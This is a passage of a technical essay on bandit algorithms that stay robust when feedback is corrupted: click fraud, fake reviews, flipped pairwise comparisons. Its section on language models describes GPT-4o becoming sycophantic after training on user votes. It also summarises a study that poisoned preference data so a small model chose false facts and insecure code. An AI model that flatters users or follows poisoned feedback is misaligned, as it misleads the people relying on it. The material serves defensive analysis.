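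For this reason, experimenters often use smaller constants than the proofs require, which is reasonable if they say so. Liu and colleagues must have done this for BARBAR. With ten arms and 100,000 rounds, the published formula gives a first phase of at least 73,600 rounds, whatever the failure probability. With evenly spaced means, that phase alone would add about 36,800 to the regret, ten times the total they report. They do not state their λ in the conference paper, so a reader cannot tell whether they tuned BARBAR as carefully as SAMBA.

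The theorem's upper limit on SAMBA's step size is 0.125 in the nine-arm problem but only about 0.036 for 30 evenly spaced arms. If the step size stayed at 0.05 in the 30-arm experiment, the theorem does not cover that result.

The gap between theory and implementation is probably even larger in the linear experiment. Tani and Futami's formula for the confidence radius has a leading constant of 409. For their finite-variance runs, it gives a radius of about 31,000, which adds a bonus of at least 2,000 to the estimated reward of every arm, although the true means lie between −1 and 1. With such bonuses, a learner would choose arms by uncertainty alone, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. Their reported curves do not fit that behaviour, so they probably used a smaller radius, to which the theorem does not apply.

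Regret computed from observed rewards can completely hide the damage from an attack. During the blanking attack, all arms return the same observed reward, so this regret is zero for every learner over those 6,000 rounds. The true-reward regret is 3,000, which the experimenter can compute directly in a simulation.

Results at a single horizon also give little evidence about growth rates. SAMBA's lead at C = 0 after 100,000 rounds could equally come from constants, though Liu and colleagues take it as a demonstration that SAMBA's regret grows like log T while the others' grows like log²T. Even from 10,000 to ten million rounds, log T grows by a factor of 1.75 and log²T by a factor of 3.1, while √T grows by a factor of 32. It is therefore much easier to distinguish √T from a logarithm in Zimmert and Seldin's plots than to distinguish log T from log²T.

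### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can refute a claim of robustness with a single bad environment. The experiment with moving means shows that Thompson sampling has no general guarantee of low regret in such environments, however well it does on random rewards. Good simulation results are weaker evidence, because they cover only the attacks that the experimenter tried. An adversary who chooses in each of 1,000 rounds whether to hide a click has 2^1000 possible plans, and a harmful one may exploit a detail of the algorithm that nobody thought to test. A worst-case proof covers all of these plans, as long as the real adversary sees no more than the theorem allows.

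Some failures are also too rare to observe. In the lower-bound example for single runs, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a bad run is below 10⁻¹⁹ when the gap is 0.1. No feasible number of repetitions could confirm or rule out an event that rare. Similarly, 100 runs cannot show that a failure probability is at most one in a million.

Simulations can measure constants that proofs overestimate and suggest which assumptions a proof does not need. Zimmert and Seldin tested ties for the best arm by giving one arm a mean loss of 9/16 and all the others 7/16, with 1,000 repetitions. Regret fell as they added more best arms, which suggested that Tsallis-INF does not need a unique best arm. Later proofs confirmed this.

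## Applying the models to clicks, reviews and feedback on AI systems

To use these bounds, a designer needs a value for C, or at least a range. Platforms usually measure false feedback in other units, such as the share of clicks that are invalid. Some systems that learn from feedback also only loosely resemble a bandit problem.

### Estimating C for a real system

C is at most the number of hostile accounts times the number of rounds each can affect times the largest change each can make in a round. Suppose a platform expects 200 hostile accounts, counts at most 50 page views per account, and filters out 80% of hostile views. At most 2,000 hostile views remain, and each can change a click reward by at most 1, so C is at most 2,000. In the running example of ten ads and a million views, Tsallis-INF then has a true-reward regret of at most 12,650 + 2C, which is 16,650 clicks.

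The same calculation helps set limits on accounts. The bound stays below the 90,000 clicks lost by picking ads at random until C reaches about 38,700, which would take an attacker about 3,900 accounts with the same cap and filters. Halving the cap doubles the number of accounts needed.

The product can be far too high, because most actions change the reward by less than the maximum. If an ad's click rate is 2%, a bot that never clicks behaves differently from a typical visitor only 2% of the time. Ten thousand views by such bots add about 200 to C, while ten thousand false clicks add about 9,800.

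For a weak adversary, the count should include hostile views in which the learner happened to show an ad the attacker didn't care about. If the attacker can edit the records, C is limited only by how many they can change, not by the number of accounts.

### When a constant share of rounds is poisoned

If hostile traffic grows with the platform, it corrupts a constant share ε of rounds, and C can be as large as εT. A bound with a term of order C then grows in proportion to T, and so can the actual loss. Suppose an adversary in the running example lowers the best ad's click rate by 0.05 and raises the others' by 0.05. All ten ads then have a click rate of 0.45, so a learner can't identify the best one from any amount of data. Measured by changes in the means, the corruption is 0.05 per round, or C = 50,000. Measured on individual clicks, it is about 54,000, because the clicks to delete and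 the clicks to add don't always fall in the same round. If the best ad is equally likely to be any of the ten, every learner loses 90,000 clicks on average. With ten million views instead of one million, C is 500,000 and the loss is 900,000.

Bots cannot delete a genuine visitor's click, but they can add visits of their own. As in the model with a fixed contamination rate, bots that click every ad except the best one can hide the gap between it and the others once they make up one visit in eleven in the running example. At more realistic click rates, such as 2% for the best ad and 1% for the others, they need only about 1% of visits. If bots only withhold clicks, by ignoring the best ad and clicking the others as often as genuine visitors do, they need 20% of visits in the running example and 50% at the lower rates.

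The timing of the bot visits matters as much as their number. If bots never exceed 2% of visits in any period, the gap stays visible and a learner designed to tolerate bots can still find the best ad. If 2% is only an average over the million views, all 20,000 hostile visits could come in the first 220,000 views and hide the gap completely during that time. A learner choosing at random over those views would lose about 18,000 genuine clicks. A platform should therefore measure the hostile share by the hour or day, especially early in a run.

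### Measured rates of false clicks

Most public figures on invalid traffic come from companies that sell fraud detection and so have an interest in reporting high numbers. Lunio, one of these companies, reports that 8.51% of paid traffic is invalid. According to MediaCat's *$63bn lost to bots as invalid traffic plagues digital advertising*, the sample was more than 2.7 billion paid clicks between August 2024 and August 2025. MediaPost's *Ad Spend Wasted On Invalid Traffic Reaches $63B* gives Lunio's rates for individual platforms.

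These rates are shares of clicks, so multiplying them by the number of page views would greatly overstate C. The table instead applies them to the 20,000 clicks recorded from a million views at a click rate of 2%. The last column shows the genuine click rate of an ad whose recorded rate is 2%, if it gets an average share of false clicks.

| Traffic | Invalid share of clicks | False clicks among 20,000 | Genuine rate behind a recorded 2% |
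|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.20% | 1,640 | 1.84% |
| All channels | 8.51% | 1,702 | 1.83% |
| X | 12.79% | 2,558 | 1.74% |
| LinkedIn | 19.88% | 3,976 | 1.60% |
| TikTok | 24.2% | 4,840 | 1.52% |

At the average rate, false clicks on one ad could hide another ad's advantage of about 9%. Larger differences, such as 2% against 1%, would remain visible if every ad received the average share. But an attacker would not spread the clicks evenly. If each of ten ads gets 100,000 views and all 1,702 false clicks go to one of them, its recorded click rate nearly doubles.

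Lunio's invalid traffic includes accidental clicks and automated scraping, which aren't hostile and probably affect most ads in similar proportions, so they probably do little to change the ads' ranking. The figures also omit the click fraud that Lykouris and colleagues described, because bots that never click produce no invalid clicks.

The estimates also vary widely. PPC Land reports that a later Lunio study of 64 million clicks put LinkedIn's rate at 13% for the third quarter of 2025 and 17.62% for the first quarter of 2026. Another detection company, Anura, put the rate for all traffic at 25–28% in 2025 and 40% by June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%*. That is about three times Lunio's figure for 2025, although the two companies may not be counting the same things. Because C is so uncertain, a budget-agnostic algorithm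 suits click data better than one that needs C in advance.

### Fake reviews

The travel site Tripadvisor rejected or removed more than 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, about 8.7% of the 31.1 million reviews it received, according to PhocusWire. Only the fakes it missed can corrupt a learner. If it caught 90% of all fakes, about 300,000 remained, or roughly 1% of the published reviews. If it caught half, 2.7 million remained, or nearly 10%. The removal count is consistent with either case, and its rise from two million the year before could reflect more fraud or better detection.

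Of the fakes, 54% were *review boosting*, in which a business or its affiliates post praise for the business. Boosting often uses little corruption. When a five-star scale is converted to rewards from 0 to 1, each star is worth 0.25. A false five-star review of a restaurant that averages four stars therefore changes the reward by 0.25, while a false one-star review changes it by 0.75.

Reviews fit the bandit model less well than clicks because the reviewer, rather than the learner, decides which arm each reward concerns. An attacker can therefore target an arm with little data. For example, 20 false five-star reviews would raise the average of a restaurant with 20 genuine reviews from three stars to four, even though they are a negligible share of the site's reviews. The learner can't prevent this by choosing arms at random. A recommender could restore the bandit setting by learning only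 from visits that it had recommended and could confirm, but it would then ignore most of its reviews.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

Many systems ask people which of two options they prefer, as in the dueling bandit problem. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies this problem with a strong adversary. In each round the learner sees the context and picks two options. The adversary sees the pair and the person's true preference, and may flip the answer before it reaches the learner. C is the number of flipped answers. Each option's reward is linear in d known features, and the probability that one option wins is a fixed function of the difference between the two rewards. Regret is the total amount by which the rewards of both chosen options fall short of the best option's reward.

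Their algorithm, RCDB, applies the uncertainty weights of CW-OFUL to the difference between the two options. It picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. Let κ again be one over the smallest slope of the curve. With a known C, the regret is of order

κ(d√T + dC)

up to logarithms, and Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for general curves.

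The dC part of the lower bound comes from the same kind of attack as the KC bound for separate arms. The adversary replaces the answer with a coin toss the first C times that the best of the d options appears in a pair. Each round uses two options, so after Cd/4 rounds at most d/2 options can have appeared C times. With ten options and C = 1,000, at least five options have appeared fewer than 1,000 times after 2,500 rounds. If the best option is one of these, every comparison involving it was a coin toss, and the learner has had no way to find it.

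For the logistic curve, the factor κ is about 9.5 if the better option wins at most 88% of the time, and about 405 if it can win 99.75% of the time. Raising the win rate from 50% to 51% changes the estimated difference in rewards by 0.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. A strong adversary can wait for such lopsided pairs and corrupt the feedback on them.

A second version of the algorithm removes κ from the √T term for the logistic curve but keeps it in the corruption term. It also adds a term that does not depend on T and is about 149 million for ten features and κ = 405, so the improvement appears only on very long runs.

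When C is unknown, the designer has to supply a guess, as with CW-OFUL. The guarantees are better without features and against a weak adversary. Di and colleagues report that a 2022 algorithm by Saha and Gaillard has regret of order C + Σ 1/Δ + √K, up to logarithms, without needing to know C.

Hostile raters are much more harmful than careless ones. If honest raters prefer the better of two answers 55% of the time, a hostile group that always votes for the worse one can hide the difference once it supplies 9.1% of the votes. If honest raters prefer the better answer 70% of the time, the group needs 28.6%. Raters who vote at random shrink the difference but don't eliminate it unless everyone votes at random.

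### Language models updated from users' feedback

Developers adjust language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a family of methods that make a model more likely to produce answers people prefer. Some of this feedback comes from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its ChatGPT assistant, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The model became *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to cause the problem. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused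 too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This feedback can be corrupted even if nobody poisoned it. The votes may have been honest reports of what users liked at the time, which is different from what OpenAI wanted the model to do. In bandit terms, the observed reward differs from the intended one by a persistent amount. If flattering answers get 0.1 more approval than they should, the corruption is about 0.1 per round, and the total grows in proportion to T. Even a robust bandit algorithm would learn to flatter once this bias was larger than the true gap.

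*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate poisoning. The attacker, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and rate answers but not edit them. The attacker used prompts that made the model give either a true or a false answer, more or less at random, and then voted for the false one. The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. The training method, KTO, learns from individual positive and negative votes.

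After training, the researchers asked the model questions without the attacker's prompts:

- For facts about invented creatures, the model chose the false statement in 51% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack. This rose to 65% if the attacker had added the target question to each prompt.
- For false financial news, the figure was 80.7%, compared with 34% before.
- For programming, the model chose insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of its own solutions.

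Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would miss the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers about creatures or news. With up to 5,000 examples, it kept its original answers even when 40% of the data were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers. They describe its effect as comparable, but their figures of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers suggest it was much smaller. They tested only small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the study could not examine.

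The most relevant result for bandit theory is that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false answer on 73% of questions. A 1% share could move an ordinary average of values between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. But the clean examples were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to correct the model's answers on this one. A linear bandit learner has the same weakness in directions it has rarely explored. A developer should therefore estimate the hostile share separately for each subject.

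A developer should also measure hostile accounts as a share of voters instead of users. Suppose a service has 100,000 genuine users, of whom 1% vote, and 100 hostile accounts that all vote. The hostile accounts are 0.1% of users but 9.1% of voters.

### How well the assumptions fit

The best arm can change as ads wear out, restaurants change owners, and developers retrain models. A learner can have low regret against a single fixed arm and still show last month's best ad all year. A platform can restart the learner at intervals, but the learner must then explore again each time, and an attacker gets a new opening phase to corrupt.

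The models assume bounded rewards, which clicks, star ratings and votes satisfy. Amounts of money spent do not, unless the platform caps them, in which case regret is measured on the capped amounts.

Suppose a platform runs a separate learner in each of 100 cities, with 10,000 views in each. An attacker with 1,000 hostile views controls 0.1% of the platform's data, but could control 10% of one city's data by sending them all there. C therefore has to be estimated for the worst-hit learner.

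According to Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report*, the company identifies some invalid clicks only after the billing period has ended, and then credits advertisers. By then a learner has already acted on those clicks. If it kept a record of each click, it can delete the false ones, recompute its averages and reconsider any ads it dropped. This is sensible, but the theorems described so far do not cover it. The batched version of BARBAT covers feedback that arrives on a schedule, but not corrections to earlier data.

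The proof for RCDB puts no condition on how contexts arise, so its guarantee holds even if an attacker invents a visitor's profile or asks any question it likes, but it requires the recorded features to be correct. If an attacker changes a genuine visitor's profile so that a football fan's clicks are recorded as a cyclist's, C no longer measures the damage.

The table shows which guarantees survive these tests.

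| System | Closest guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ads shown without visitor data, attacked by bots | Tsallis-INF or BARBAT | A theorem if the gaps are stable and clicks arrive before the next decision (or, for BARBAT, before the next batch) |
| Ads whose click records an attacker can edit | Widened elimination | A theorem if the assumed bound on C is high enough |
| Choices between pairs of options with known features | RCDB | A theorem if rewards are linear in the features and the guess for C is high enough |
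| Review sites | None | A heuristic, because reviewers choose the arms |
| Language models trained on votes | RCDB's weighting | A heuristic, because the model is not linear and training happens in large batches |

For language models, the heuristic is to limit how much votes count on subjects with little other feedback. A simpler measure with the same purpose is to cap the number of votes counted from each account. Neither has a regret bound, so a developer would have to test them against attacks such as those of Hillel and colleagues.

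### Checking a sample of the feedback

No algorithm that relies only on observed rewards can keep its regret sublinear against an attacker who may alter every reward. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* shows that a learner can do so if it may request the true reward of the arm it has just played. The simplest method is to verify every reward until one arm is best with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then play that arm for the remaining rounds and ignore all further feedback. Its regret is of order Σ log T/Δ however much the attacker alters the rewards, and it needs on the order of Σ log T/Δ² checks. The paper also proves that any algorithm needs on the order of log T checks to have logarithmic regret under every attack.

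In the running example, active arm elimination with this failure probability drops the inferior ads after about 12,250 showings each. The platform would lose about 11,000 clicks and check about 122,500 views. That is 12% of a million views, which is expensive to check. Over a billion views, the platform would check only about 178,000, or 0.02%. The method stops learning once it has chosen an ad, so it does not protect against that ad getting worse later.

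If the learner can check only B rewards and an attacker can alter all the others, regret is at least of order T√(K/B) on some problems. The unchecked rewards are then useless, and B genuine observations cannot reveal gaps much smaller than √(K/B). With 10 options, a million views and 10,000 checks, this gap is about 0.03 and the regret is of order 31,600. If a check counts as much as a lost click, the total of checks and regret is at least of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million views.

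When the attacker is weak and has a limited budget, a version of BARBAR can combine verified and unverified data. It verifies the first B/K plays of each arm and later keeps the arm's estimated mean within a margin of the verified average. Ignoring logarithms, the corruption term in its regret is K times the smaller of C and T/√(B/K). In the running example, verification reduces this term below 100,000 only if B exceeds 100,000.

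Checks also help a platform estimate C. If it examines 1,000 random records and finds 20 false ones, the false share is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%, or 11,000 to 29,000 false records in a million. If it finds none, the share is probably below 0.3%. But a random sample can easily miss a small attack at a critical time. The attack on two-arm elimination described earlier changed about 285 rewards out of a million, and 1,000 random checks would have a 75% chance of missing all of them. The platform should therefore check the opening phase much more heavily, along with any record that would cause it to drop an arm.

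These theorems assume that a check reveals the true reward, but often it reveals only that a record is false. A platform may find out that a bot made a click without learning whether a real visitor would have clicked, and a hotel can confirm that a reviewer never stayed there without knowing what a real guest would have written. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* leaves this weaker kind of check as an open problem.
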